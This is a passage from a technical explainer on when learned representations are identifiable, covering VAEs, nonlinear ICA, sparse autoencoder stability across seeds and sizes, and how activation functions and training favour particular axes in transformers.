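The 2020 version of the study, with over 14,000 models and an eighth dataset of real robot-arm images, adds a reason to distrust the disentanglement scores themselves. Locatello and colleagues show two models that look about equally disentangled. One measure scores them 0.66 and 0.33, and another scores them 0.77 and 0.94, which reverses their order. Higher scores also did not reliably mean that a classifier needed fewer labelled examples, although Locatello and colleagues caution that few of their models were well disentangled.

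### Why VAEs often find the factors anyway

Some runs do recover the factors well, even though the prior is a round Gaussian with no preferred axes. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019) traced this to a computational shortcut in which the encoder gives each coordinate its own variance but no covariances. Its distribution for any one image therefore can't be tilted relative to the axes.

For example, if the decoder is linear, then x = Wz + noise, where the noise has variance 1. By Bayes' rule, the exact distribution of z given x is Gaussian, with inverse covariance matrix I + WᵀW. Its off-diagonal entries are zero only if the columns of W are perpendicular, meaning that different coordinates of z change the image in perpendicular directions.

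Suppose two coordinates have perpendicular effects of sizes 2 and 1. The posterior's inverse covariance is then diagonal, with entries 5 and 2, so the encoder can match the posterior exactly. If we rotate the code's axes by 45 degrees, the model still gives every image the same probability, but the inverse covariance now has 3.5 on the diagonal and 1.5 off it. The best axis-aligned Gaussian then has a KL divergence of ½ ln(3.5²/10), or about 0.10, from the posterior. With β = 1, this lowers the objective by the same amount for every image, so training favours the original axes.

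With a nonlinear decoder, the same pressure acts on small changes around each point, but it doesn't always help. If both effects had size 2, WᵀW would be the same for every rotation, so the pressure wouldn't favour any axes. When it does favour some axes, they resemble principal components, which depend on how strongly each direction changes the pixels. These axes match the factors only if the factors happen to have perpendicular effects of different sizes. All the models in the large experiment had this kind of encoder, and the seed still mattered a great deal.

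### Sources whose distributions change

A more dependable solution is to use extra information that comes with each data point, called an *auxiliary variable* u, such as the time of a recording or the hospital that produced a scan. The usual assumptions are that the sources are independent once u is known, and that their distributions change with u in enough different ways.

The change matters because a scrambling function has to preserve all of these distributions at once. Suppose two independent Gaussian voices each have variance 1 in the first minute of a recording. Plotted against each other, their samples form a round cloud, which any rotation preserves. If one voice then doubles in amplitude, its variance rises to 4 and the cloud becomes an ellipse. A 45-degree rotation would now give coordinates with a covariance of 1.5, so they would no longer be independent and the rotation can be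 ruled out.

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) used time to separate nonlinear mixtures. They cut a recording into segments and trained a network to tell which segment a data point came from. Linear ICA on the network's last hidden layer then completes the separation, up to a fixed transformation of each source.

The number of different conditions required can be a problem. Guarantees for recovering all n sources typically require at least 2n + 1 values of u, or 21 for ten sources. *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) lowers this number by also assuming that some sources don't affect some of the observed variables. Its proof then separates the sources within smaller groups. If the largest group has three members, seven values of u are enough, however many sources there are overall.

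These guarantees assume unlimited data. Lyu and Fu gave the first finite-sample bound in 2022, and Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, derives one with a matching lower bound. The number of samples needed is proportional to

(d + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ),

where d is the number of sources, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and ε is 1 minus the average correlation between true and recovered sources. Δ is the smallest KL divergence between the source distributions for any two values of u.

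There are good reasons not to plan a study around this formula. It implies that 20 times as much data cuts the error by a factor of about 4.5, but the fitted trend in the best of Jiang's training set-ups implies a cut of only 0.4 percent. In one experiment with ten sources, 5,000 samples was reported to be enough for an error of 0.10, while in another with the same numbers of sources and samples, the errors were between 0.53 and 0.65. Jiang blames imperfect optimisation. When training started near the true solution, the error did fall with more data, but only from 0.58 to 0.51.

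The definition of Δ also looks too weak. Δ could be large even if u affected only one source, and the four-step construction could then mix all the other sources without changing anything observable.

### Sources that affect different parts of the data

Other approaches restrict f instead of relying on an auxiliary variable. They use the *Jacobian* of f, the table of derivatives that shows how much each observed variable changes when each source changes slightly.

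Suppose source A affects pixels 1 to 3 and source B affects pixels 3 to 5. The Jacobian then has six nonzero entries. If we replace the sources with two arbitrary mixtures of them, each mixture affects all five pixels, so the Jacobian has ten. A carefully chosen mixture can cancel at pixel 3, but it still affects the other four pixels. Any pair that includes a mixture therefore has at least seven nonzero entries, so the true sources give the sparsest Jacobian.

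*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) proves a family of theorems based on this idea. It defines factors by how they act on the data rather than by their distribution. A factor can consist of several numbers, such as all those that describe one object. The paper also discusses when each condition would fail for images of several objects.

| Condition | What it requires | When it fails |
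|---|---|---|
| Disjointness | No two factors affect the same pixel | Shadows, reflections, transparency, partial occlusion |
| Mutual non-inclusion | Affected areas may overlap, but neither contains the other | An object is visible only through its reflection |
| Sparsity gap | Every mixture of factors makes the Jacobian less sparse | For one-number factors, only if more than half of the affected pixels are shared |
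| Second-order separability | The image is a sum of separate images, one per factor | Most shadows, reflections and occlusions |

Suppose the true factors meet one of these conditions and can't be split further. Then a learned decoder that fits the data and meets the same condition recovers them, up to order and an invertible transformation within each factor. (Some of the theorems need extra technical conditions.)

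None of this requires statistical independence, so cars and roads can appear together arbitrarily often. But each factor must be able to vary a little while the others stay fixed, which rules out concepts that strictly exclude each other.

The weaker conditions are harder to use. Matthes and colleagues note that nobody can optimise the sparsity gap directly, so they tried a simpler penalty on synthetic data. The penalty worked when factors shared few observed variables, but training got stuck in bad solutions more often as the overlap grew.

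### Sources with independent or diverse influences

Sparsity is a poor assumption when every source affects everything, as the voices at a party do. *Independent mechanism analysis* instead assumes that the sources' influences are unrelated to one another. At the party, this would mean that the speakers did not choose their positions to suit each other or the microphones. Gresele and colleagues turn the idea into geometry by requiring the columns of the Jacobian J to be perpendicular at every point:

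log |det J| = Σᵢ log ‖∂f/∂sᵢ‖.

The left side measures the volume of the box whose edges are the columns, and the right side measures the volume it would have if the edges were perpendicular. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, which makes the assumption somewhat plausible. The map from a radius and an angle to a point in the plane satisfies it exactly, because changing the radius moves the point at right angles to the direction it moves when the angle changes.

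The condition excludes many false solutions. Gresele and colleagues prove that the Darmois construction violates it whenever some of the observed variables depend on each other. They also generated 1,000 random two-source mixtures that satisfy the condition, and every Darmois solution they learned from these mixtures violated it.

But the condition can leave more than one answer. For example, if the angle is uniform and the radius has a suitable distribution, the horizontal and vertical positions are independent Gaussians. Radius and angle then explain the data as well as the two positions do, and in both pairs the variables are independent and have perpendicular influences. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (Nguyen and Fu, 2025) states that existing theory guarantees only local identifiability, which excludes alternatives close to the true solution but not distant ones.

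Nguyen and Fu require the sources' influences to be diverse instead of perpendicular. Each observed variable's sensitivities to the d sources form a point in d dimensions. These points must all lie in a diamond-shaped region whose corners represent variables that respond to only one source. The points must also be spread widely enough that the shape they span contains the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the diamond. This shape may touch the ellipsoid only where the diamond does. Roughly, each source must strongly raise at least one variable and strongly lower another, which takes at least 2d observed variables. The sources may be dependent, and every source may affect every variable.

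An autoencoder can find such sources if it is trained to reconstruct the data while making the volume spanned by the Jacobian's columns as large as possible. A limit on the total sensitivity of each observed variable keeps the volume from growing without bound. The best solution provably recovers every source, except for the sources' order and how each is stretched. If the condition holds only at N sample points, the average error is at most roughly 1/√N, provided that the points cover the space densely and the functions are well behaved.

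In the hardest synthetic test, which had five sources and 60 observed variables, the sources recovered by the new method explained 87 percent of the variance in the true sources. A method based on sparsity reached 60 percent, independent mechanism analysis 53 percent and a plain autoencoder 47 percent. With three sources, the new method's score fell from 90 percent with 40 observed variables to 64 percent with five, one fewer than the method requires. The method also recovered five regulators almost perfectly from the simulated activity of 178 genes.

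These results are promising, but they probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. In the synthetic tests, Nguyen and Fu chose the penalty strengths using separate data with known sources, which real applications don't have.

### How much can real data confirm?

The assumption that the sources are independent can't be tested on its own, because the Darmois construction can turn any continuous data into independent coordinates. Assumptions about how the source distributions change with u can be refuted. Researchers can check whether the data differ between values of u, and whether a single unmixing function gives independent coordinates for all of them, including values held out of training. A function built to work for one value of u would usually fail for the others. These checks still can't confirm that the distributions change in enough different ways to separate every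 source.

Assumptions about the Jacobian are harder to check because they concern the true f, which nobody observes. Anyone can compute the learned decoder's Jacobian, but training pushed it to be sparse, perpendicular or diverse, so finding that property afterwards is weak evidence that f has it. It is more informative when no decoder with the required property can reconstruct the data, because then either the assumption is wrong or the optimisation is poor. Counting variables is also easy, but having 2d of them doesn't make their sensitivities diverse.

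Retraining from other seeds is a useful check on any of these methods. Large differences between runs mean that the assumptions don't determine a single answer or the optimiser doesn't find it. Agreement is weaker evidence that the axes are right, because a shared bias can lead every run to the same wrong axes. The VAE's preference for perpendicular effects might do this.

The best support therefore comes from knowing how the data were produced. For example, when opaque objects are photographed under diffuse light, there is good reason to expect little overlap between the pixels that different objects affect. Similarly, biologists have experimental evidence about which genes some regulators control.

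## Can sparsity identify more concepts than there are dimensions?

Most of the methods so far assume that there are no more sources than measurements. This assumption may well be false for language models. The residual stream of Pythia-160M, a small language model, has 768 dimensions, but the model's training text mentions far more than 768 people, places and topics. If each of these concepts has its own direction, the directions can't all be perpendicular and don't form a basis. We might still be able to identify the directions from the data if each piece of text involves only a few of the concepts.

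### How a network can store extra features

The toy models that Elhage and colleagues used to demonstrate superposition in 2022 were small networks trained on artificial data. Each input x is a list of n features. Every feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

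h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W is the direction that stores feature i. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on more important features.

One dimension can hold two features if W = (1, −1) and b = 0. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If the first feature is 0.7 and the second is 0, the outputs are 0.7 and 0, which is correct. If both features are 0.7, h is 0, so both outputs are 0 and both features are lost. This loss is rare when features are sparse. If each feature is independently active 10 percent of the time, exactly one is active 18 percent of the time and both are active 1 percent of the time. Without the ReLU, the second output in the first example would be −0.7 instead of 0. Because of this interference, a linear network never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions.

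Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90 percent, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, so an active feature also produces a weak signal for its neighbours, but a negative b can remove most of that interference.

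The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. However, Elhage and colleagues chose the features and their sparsity, and they caution that it is unclear how much of their results carries over to real networks.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to undo superposition. It turns an activation vector x with N numbers into a code z with K numbers, where K is much larger than N, and then rebuilds x from the code:

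z = σ(W(x − b)), x̂ = Dz + b.

The K columns of D are directions in activation space and together form the *dictionary*. The function σ sets most of the code to zero. In a TopK SAE, it keeps the k largest entries, and training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². Older SAEs use ReLU for σ and add an *L1 penalty*, a constant times the sum of the code's entries. They fix the length of every direction at 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the codes and lengthening the directions. An "SAE feature" is one direction together with its entry in the code.

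Typical values for Pythia-160M are K = 4,096 and k = 40. Finding the best sparse code for a given dictionary is NP-hard in general. The encoder only multiplies by one matrix and applies σ, so it can only approximate the best code.

### When is a sparse code unique?

Suppose a dictionary has four directions in a plane: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (2, 1)/√5 and d₄ = (1, 2)/√5. Then

(3, 3) = 3d₁ + 3d₂ = √5d₃ + √5d₄.

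Both codes are exact and use two directions, so the objective of a TopK SAE with k = 2 doesn't distinguish between them. An L1 penalty would be lower for the second, whose entries add up to about 4.5 instead of 6. With k = 1, this ambiguity doesn't arise, since the point (3, 0), for example, can only be written as 3d₁.

The *spark* of a dictionary is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. Here it is 3, because any three vectors in a plane are dependent. If a point had two different codes with at most k nonzero entries each, their difference would give a combination of at most 2k columns that adds up to zero. This can't happen if the spark is greater than 2k, so every k-sparse code is unique in that case.

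Computing the spark of a large dictionary takes too long, so theorists also use two other conditions. *Coherence*, μ, is the largest absolute cosine between any two columns, and codes are unique if μ(2k − 1) < 1. For k = 40, μ would have to be below 0.013. But any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.033, so this guarantee can't apply beyond k = 15.

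The *restricted isometry property* requires ‖Dz‖² to be between (1 − δ)‖z‖² and (1 + δ)‖z‖² for every sufficiently sparse z, where δ is less than 1. Roughly, the columns in every small group must be nearly perpendicular to one another. Random dictionaries can satisfy this at higher k than the coherence condition allows, but verifying it directly for groups of 40 columns out of 4,096 would mean checking more than 10⁹⁶ groups.

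An SAE also has to learn the dictionary. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a theorem for this case. If two dictionaries meet the spark condition and both exactly rebuild a suitable set of points from k-sparse codes, they must be the same up to the order and scale of their columns. The number of points the theorem needs is k times the square of the number of possible k-column groups. For a dictionary with K columns, that is 940,800 points when K = 16 and k = 3, and more than 10¹⁹⁴ when K = 4,096 and k = 40.

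Fewer points can be enough in practice. With K = 16, k = 3 and 50,000 artificial data points, TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for SAEs with an L1 penalty. But SAEs trained on real activations never reconstruct them exactly, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to those SAEs.

### Stable dictionaries with unstable codes

Nelson and colleagues define a form of statistical identifiability by comparing two SAEs of the same design, trained independently on unlimited data. The design is nearly identifiable if we can reorder one SAE's features, and flip signs where necessary, so that the two dictionaries nearly match and the codes nearly match for almost every input.

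The definition includes the codes because a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that there is a dictionary for which, given any continuous encoder, another encoder rebuilds the inputs equally well but activates different features on some of them. Their proof uses pairs of directions like those in the example above, where one encoder could use d₁ and d₂ for the point (3, 3) and another could use d₃ and d₄. The proof's dictionary is very artificial because all its directions lie in a space of only k dimensions, so the theorem doesn't show that trained SAEs have this problem.

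They name three obstacles to identifiability in practice, and change the SAE to address each one.

1. Most SAEs allow only positive codes, so a property that varies in both directions needs two opposite columns, which have the highest possible coherence. The modified SAE allows negative entries and keeps the k largest in absolute value.
2. Columns that are active together may be too similar. An added penalty pushes them towards being perpendicular, but only in combinations that the data actually produce, which makes it cheap to compute.
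3. The usual encoder is too simple to find good codes. The replacement refines its code in five steps.

Nelson and colleagues also prove that two SAEs have nearly the same dictionaries and codes under three conditions: their reconstruction error is low, dictionary columns that occur together are close enough to perpendicular, and features occur in varied combinations and amounts. While formalising the proof in Lean, a proof assistant, they found that their original assumption about the amounts was too weak and replaced it.

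With the changes, two runs on artificial data built from 4,096 random directions agreed almost perfectly. The average cosine between their matched directions rose from 0.61 to 0.999, and the overlap between their codes (the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either) rose from 0.11 to 0.997. The results on Pythia-160M were much weaker.

| SAE | Reconstruction error | Cosine of matched directions | Overlap of active features |
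|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative codes | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With negative codes and penalty | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With all three changes | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

With 40 active features, an overlap of 0.40 means the two codes share about 23 features, and 0.63 means they share about 31. Negative codes alone gave the most stable result. The five-step encoder rebuilt the activations best but made the codes slightly less stable than those of a standard SAE. On the vision model DINOv2, the version with negative codes and the penalty had the highest overlap, 0.59, compared with 0.52 for the standard SAE.

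Nelson and colleagues mainly blame optimisation for the remaining instability. It could also arise if real activations aren't sums of a few fixed directions, for instance because some concepts don't lie along single directions.

### Atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation vector is exactly f(x) = Az(x), where A has M columns, z(x) has at most K positive entries and the rest are zero, and sparse codes can be recovered reliably from A. They call features that meet these conditions atomic. They prove that the dictionary A is unique in that any other dictionary that describes every vector exactly must either have at least M columns and use more than K features for some inputs, or use at least 2K features for some inputs. Earlier uniqueness theorems compared only dictionaries of the same size and sparsity.

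The proof requires the features to be *rich*. For every set of K features, there must be inputs that activate exactly that set, in enough different proportions that no finite number of lower-dimensional slices contains them all. Real concepts can't easily meet this condition. If K were 2, for example, some text would have to activate "poodle" and "Paris" but not "dog". The theorem also assumes that atomic features exist, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that its conclusion is strong enough that one could take it as evidence against this assumption.

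Their second main result, the *recovery principle*, covers SAEs that are too small to hold every feature. Let pᵢ be the probability that feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities for all but the m most common features. An SAE with m features whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible then approximately recovers every feature for which

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where C doesn't depend on m or M. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and more features pass the test. Larger SAEs should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones. The result assumes that no feature always occurs with another and that k equals the true K, which nobody knows for a real network.

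Peng and colleagues illustrate this with vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might save space by inventing the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would also need a word such as "nosidewalk", and would have to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". With the same number of words in their vocabulary, they could have had "tree" and "sidewalk", and described the lone tree with one word. A limited vocabulary therefore tends to include the basic words that are useful most often.

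Peng and colleagues' theorem guarantees recovery of only a small fraction of an SAE's features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², the guarantee covers on the order of √m features, or about 64 for an SAE with m = 4,096 features. Their simulations recovered many more.

They then tested three predictions on Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, two models that turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features and counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

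The first prediction was that many features of a small SAE would recur in all larger ones. In the 4,096-feature SAEs, 73 percent of the directions for Gemini and 69 percent for Nemotron had a match in all five larger SAEs. When Peng and colleagues matched features by when they were active instead of by direction, the figures were 60 and 66 percent.

The second was that SAEs trained on different texts would share features. Between 26 and 59 percent of SAE directions matched across pairs of training sets. For principal components, the figure was at most 15 percent and usually about 1 percent or less. One of the five training sets includes the other four, so some pairs share texts, and the lower SAE figures therefore seem more informative to me. Principal components are an easy baseline to beat, since they depend heavily on the variances in the data.

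The third was that large SAEs would recover both general and specific concepts. On labelled hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 features had the highest average recovery at every level.

### Different seeds, different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed that sets an SAE's initial weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one, once by their encoder directions and once by their decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

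By this test, two SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their features, and two with 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of one SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, so a single run can miss meaningful features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a useful way of dividing up activations rather than a list of the model's true features.

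Song and colleagues are more optimistic. TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached an average cosine of 0.80 between matched decoder directions. The average was 0.96 for the most common features and 0.51 for the rarest. A language model also compared written descriptions of the matched features, and it rated pairs with similar directions as much closer in meaning than pairs with less similar directions.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning reproducible features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens (words or word fragments). An SAE trained on 5 million tokens for the language model Gemma-2-2B reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2 percent of its features closely matched features in the reference.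 With 50 million tokens, the share rose to 29 percent.

Changing the training objective can make some features more stable. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) train an SAE to rebuild activations using only its first feature, then its first two, and so on. This encourages the most useful features to come first. On Gemma-2-2B, roughly the first thousand of the SAE's 4,096 features were more stable than those of comparison SAEs that order features only in groups. However, average stability across all features was lower.

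Wang and colleagues also state a theorem that this objective exactly recovers the true features in order of frequency whenever sparse codes are unique. That can't be right in general. Suppose two equally common features of strength 1 never occur together, their directions have a cosine of 0.8, and the SAE can use only one feature at a time. With the true directions, the average error is 0.5 when only the first is available and 0 when both are. A direction halfway between them gives an error of 0.1 in either case. If the two cases have equal weight, the halfway direction has a lower average error than the true directions, 0.1 compared with 0.25.

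### Feature splitting

Features also change with the size of the SAE. A small SAE may have one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger one has separate features for base64 digits, base64 letters and so on. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) argues that this *feature splitting* follows from the training objective and isn't evidence that the network lacks the general concept.

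Suppose a network represents a poodle as the sum of a "dog" direction and a perpendicular "poodle" direction, each with strength 1. Using both directions adds 2 to the L1 penalty. A single direction halfway between them reconstructs the same vector but adds only √2, or about 1.4. If every breed gets such a combined direction, the SAE no longer needs a general "dog" feature, even though the network has one.

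Peng and colleagues describe the same effect, but predict that general features return in large enough SAEs. In their experiment, the feature for words beginning with "a" became less accurate as the SAE grew and features for "ab", "ap" and other prefixes took over, but it recovered at the largest sizes. The dip in accuracy disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many active features per input as the largest ones.

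Dorrell, by contrast, finds that dictionaries keep refining their categories as they widen. The two accounts use different objectives. An L1 penalty is always lower for a combined "dog and poodle" direction than for two separate ones, however large the dictionary is. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, so it can use both directions and keep the general feature, as long as it stays within its limit of k active features.

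### Interpretable features in random networks

The structure that an SAE finds may come from the text rather than what the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights. They scored each feature by having one language model describe it from examples and another use the description to judge whether highlighted words in new texts activated it.

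In many settings, especially with larger models, SAEs on random networks scored about as well as SAEs on trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, which removed any consistent link between words and activations. Individual words are already sparse and easy to describe, and a random network seems to preserve much of that structure.

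The features themselves mostly responded to one or a few tokens in random networks, whereas in trained networks they responded to more varied tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that average interpretability scores can't establish that SAEs learn something from trained networks. The same concern applies to stability, because features that reflect word statistics could recur across seeds, sizes and datasets. Repeating Peng and colleagues' tests on random networks would help to show whether stable features reflect these statistics or what the networks learned in training.

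### Do the results conflict?

The headline numbers differ partly because they measure different things.

| Study | What differed between the SAEs | Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Random seed | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% and 42% of features |
| Song and colleagues | Random seed | Average decoder cosine | 0.80 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 50 million or 500 million training tokens | Strict one-to-one match | 29% of features |
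| Peng and colleagues | Dictionary size | Decoder cosine at least 0.7 | About 70% of features in the 4,096-feature SAE |
| Peng and colleagues | Training texts | Decoder cosine at least 0.7 | 26–59% of features |

An average cosine of 0.80 could mean that every pair of features has a cosine of 0.80, or that four fifths of the pairs are identical and the rest perpendicular, so it doesn't show what share of features match. Song and colleagues also selected the training settings that gave the highest consistency. Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule requires the encoders to agree as well.

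Peng and colleagues' 70 percent is also compatible with Paulo and Belrose's 30 percent. About 2,900 features from the small SAE recur in the largest one, but they make up only 2 percent of its 131,072 features, and the other 98 percent could change with every seed. Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs share a smaller proportion of their features, but the number they share could still grow, as the recovery principle predicts. For instance, 42 percent of 32,768 is about 14,000, while 30 percent of 131,072 is about 39,000, though these figures come from different models.

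Song and colleagues' experiments on artificial data show that disagreement between runs doesn't rule out true features either. When an SAE had twice as many features as the data, its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true ones, but only 0.77 with those from another run. The extra features gave the SAE several good ways to represent the same thing, and different runs learned different ones.

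Studies disagree about how stable TopK SAEs are. Song and colleagues found them among the most consistent designs, but Paulo and Belrose found them less stable than SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at similar sparsity. It is also unclear how much a feature's frequency explains its stability. Common features were more stable in Song and colleagues' and Peng and colleagues' experiments, but many of the unshared features in Paulo and Belrose's were active more often than the shared ones. Peng and colleagues studied embeddings of whole texts, while the seed experiments used layers inside language models. A fairer comparison would vary seed, size and sparsity while keeping the activations and matching rule the same.

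The unstable features may still contain some reproducible structure. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that change between seeds contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and cluster in low-dimensional subspaces that do recur. If so, the data would determine the subspaces but not the axes within them, much as ICA can't determine the directions of several Gaussian sources.

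## What in a network's design and training makes some axes special?

ICA and sparse autoencoders look for axes in the statistics of the activations. A network's architecture and training algorithm can also treat some axes differently, and researchers can test this by changing one component at a time.

### Where a rotation makes no difference

Brown and colleagues' two-matrix network computes the same function if we insert a rotation and then undo it. The residual stream of a transformer has the same symmetry. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix V, and writes to it by adding the output of another matrix W. Suppose we apply a rotation R to every stream vector h, and replace every writing matrix W with RW and every reading matrix V with VRᵀ. Each layer still receives VRᵀRh = Vh, so the network computes the same function.

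Transformers also rescale the stream vector before a layer reads it. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. This number depends only on the vector's length, so rotating before or after RMSNorm gives the same result, as *ARO* (2026) explains. RMSNorm usually then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale, but we can fold those scales into the reading matrix. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect anything unusual along the stream's own axes.

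### How an activation function picks out axes

The nonlinear function in a layer, or *activation function*, usually acts on each coordinate separately, which breaks the rotational symmetry. For example, ReLU changes (1, −1) to (1, 0). If we first rotate the point by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). Inserting a rotation before ReLU and undoing it afterwards can therefore change the result.

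Swapping two coordinates before ReLU and swapping them back afterwards still has no effect. With tanh, we can also flip a coordinate's sign before and flip it back afterwards, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). A function that acts on each coordinate separately therefore fixes the axes up to order, and sometimes sign.

An activation function can also treat all directions alike. One example is a version of tanh that shrinks the whole vector without turning it:

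f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) · x/‖x‖.

| Input (length 1.41) | Ordinary tanh | Rotation-symmetric tanh |
|---|---|---|
| (1.41, 0) | (0.89, 0), length 0.89 | (0.89, 0), length 0.89 |
| (1, 1) | (0.76, 0.76), length 1.08 | (0.63, 0.63), length 0.89 |

We can also move the special axes. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) notes that if we rotate the input, apply an ordinary activation function and rotate back, the function acts along new axes, the columns of the rotation matrix.

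### Do representations follow the activation function?

Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, used this idea to test whether representations line up with the axes of the activation function. Bird trained small autoencoders to compress and rebuild images of handwritten digits or small colour photographs. The networks used a form of tanh that acted along chosen directions instead of the standard axes. The rest of the set-up avoided favouring any axes. For example, the initial weights came from a Gaussian distribution, and the networks had no normalisation.

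To look for clusters, Bird swept a cone around the plane spanned by each pair of chosen directions and measured the share of activation vectors inside the cone at each angle. In the main experiment, the cone covered vectors within about 26 degrees of its centre. If activations cluster along the chosen directions, the share should peak whenever the cone passes one. These peaks appeared after training but not before, and in some planes they contained around 90 percent of the data. Sweeping the cone around planes spanned by random directions, or by the standard axes, gave no comparable signal.

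When Bird used an activation function with n + 1 evenly spaced special directions in n dimensions, the activations in small autoencoders collected as far from those directions as possible, but in larger ones they collected along them. An activation function can therefore shape a representation without giving each special direction its own cluster.

In the main experiment, Bird measured activations before they passed through the activation function, so the function couldn't have clustered them directly. Training must have adjusted the earlier weights, presumably to put activations where the function would be most useful.

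A follow-up by Bird (2025), *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared ordinary tanh with the rotation-symmetric version in otherwise identical autoencoders. In all five networks with ordinary tanh, the activations formed narrow, dense beams, either along the axes or diagonally between them, while those in the rotation-symmetric networks stayed spread out fairly smoothly. During training, the number of activations near the planes Bird examined rose from about 2,000 to about 200,000 with ordinary tanh but stayed near 2,000 with the rotation-symmetric version (one image can count in several planes).

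Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero, differed from its rotation-symmetric version in a similar way. In deeper networks, some clusters appeared with rotation-symmetric tanh, but they didn't line up with the axes and probably reflect the images or the task.

These networks are tiny, and much of the evidence is density plots that readers have to judge by eye. But the comparisons changed only the activation function, so the difference is hard to attribute to the data. The result also fits the earlier finding that rotating a layer's units makes them less interpretable only if the layer has a nonlinear function.

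In a transformer, this explanation applies to the neurons in the MLP blocks, but not to the residual stream.

### Outliers where theory predicts none

The residual stream nevertheless has the outlier coordinates described earlier, so something must favour its axes. If features pointed in random directions, each would typically contribute only about 1/√d of its size to any one coordinate, or about 3 percent in a stream with d = 1,280 coordinates.

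Elhage and colleagues measured the effect by computing the kurtosis over all the coordinates of one activation vector, then averaging over many tokens. ICA instead computes the kurtosis of one coordinate over many data points. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like draws from a Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of about 0. Outliers raise it sharply. If 1,279 coordinates follow a standard Gaussian and one equals 20, the excess kurtosis is about 71.

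The real stream scored far above 0, and randomly rotating the same activations brought the score to almost exactly 0. A high score is good evidence that the axes are special, but a score of 0 doesn't prove that they are arbitrary, because the features could be Gaussian.

Outliers still appear when layer normalisation, one suspected cause, is changed so that it no longer depends on the axes. The standard form, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale, and both steps depend on the axes. When Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a form of RMSNorm that has a single learned scale and so treats all rotations alike, the outliers remained and, if anything, became more extreme. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) also found outliers with a form of normalisation that has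 no learned scales.

Limited numerical precision was another possible explanation. Computers lose digits when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a network might benefit from keeping large values in their own coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues rotated an entire trained model. The rotation changed the loss far less than training from a different random seed does.

Elhage and colleagues tested models with random rotations between the stream and the layers. When every layer used the same rotation, the outliers reappeared on the axes in which the layers computed, but only slight traces remained when each layer used a different rotation. The outliers therefore seem to require many layers that work along the same axes. By elimination, the researchers suspected the training algorithm, Adam, though they said they had not proved it.

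### Why Adam depends on the axes

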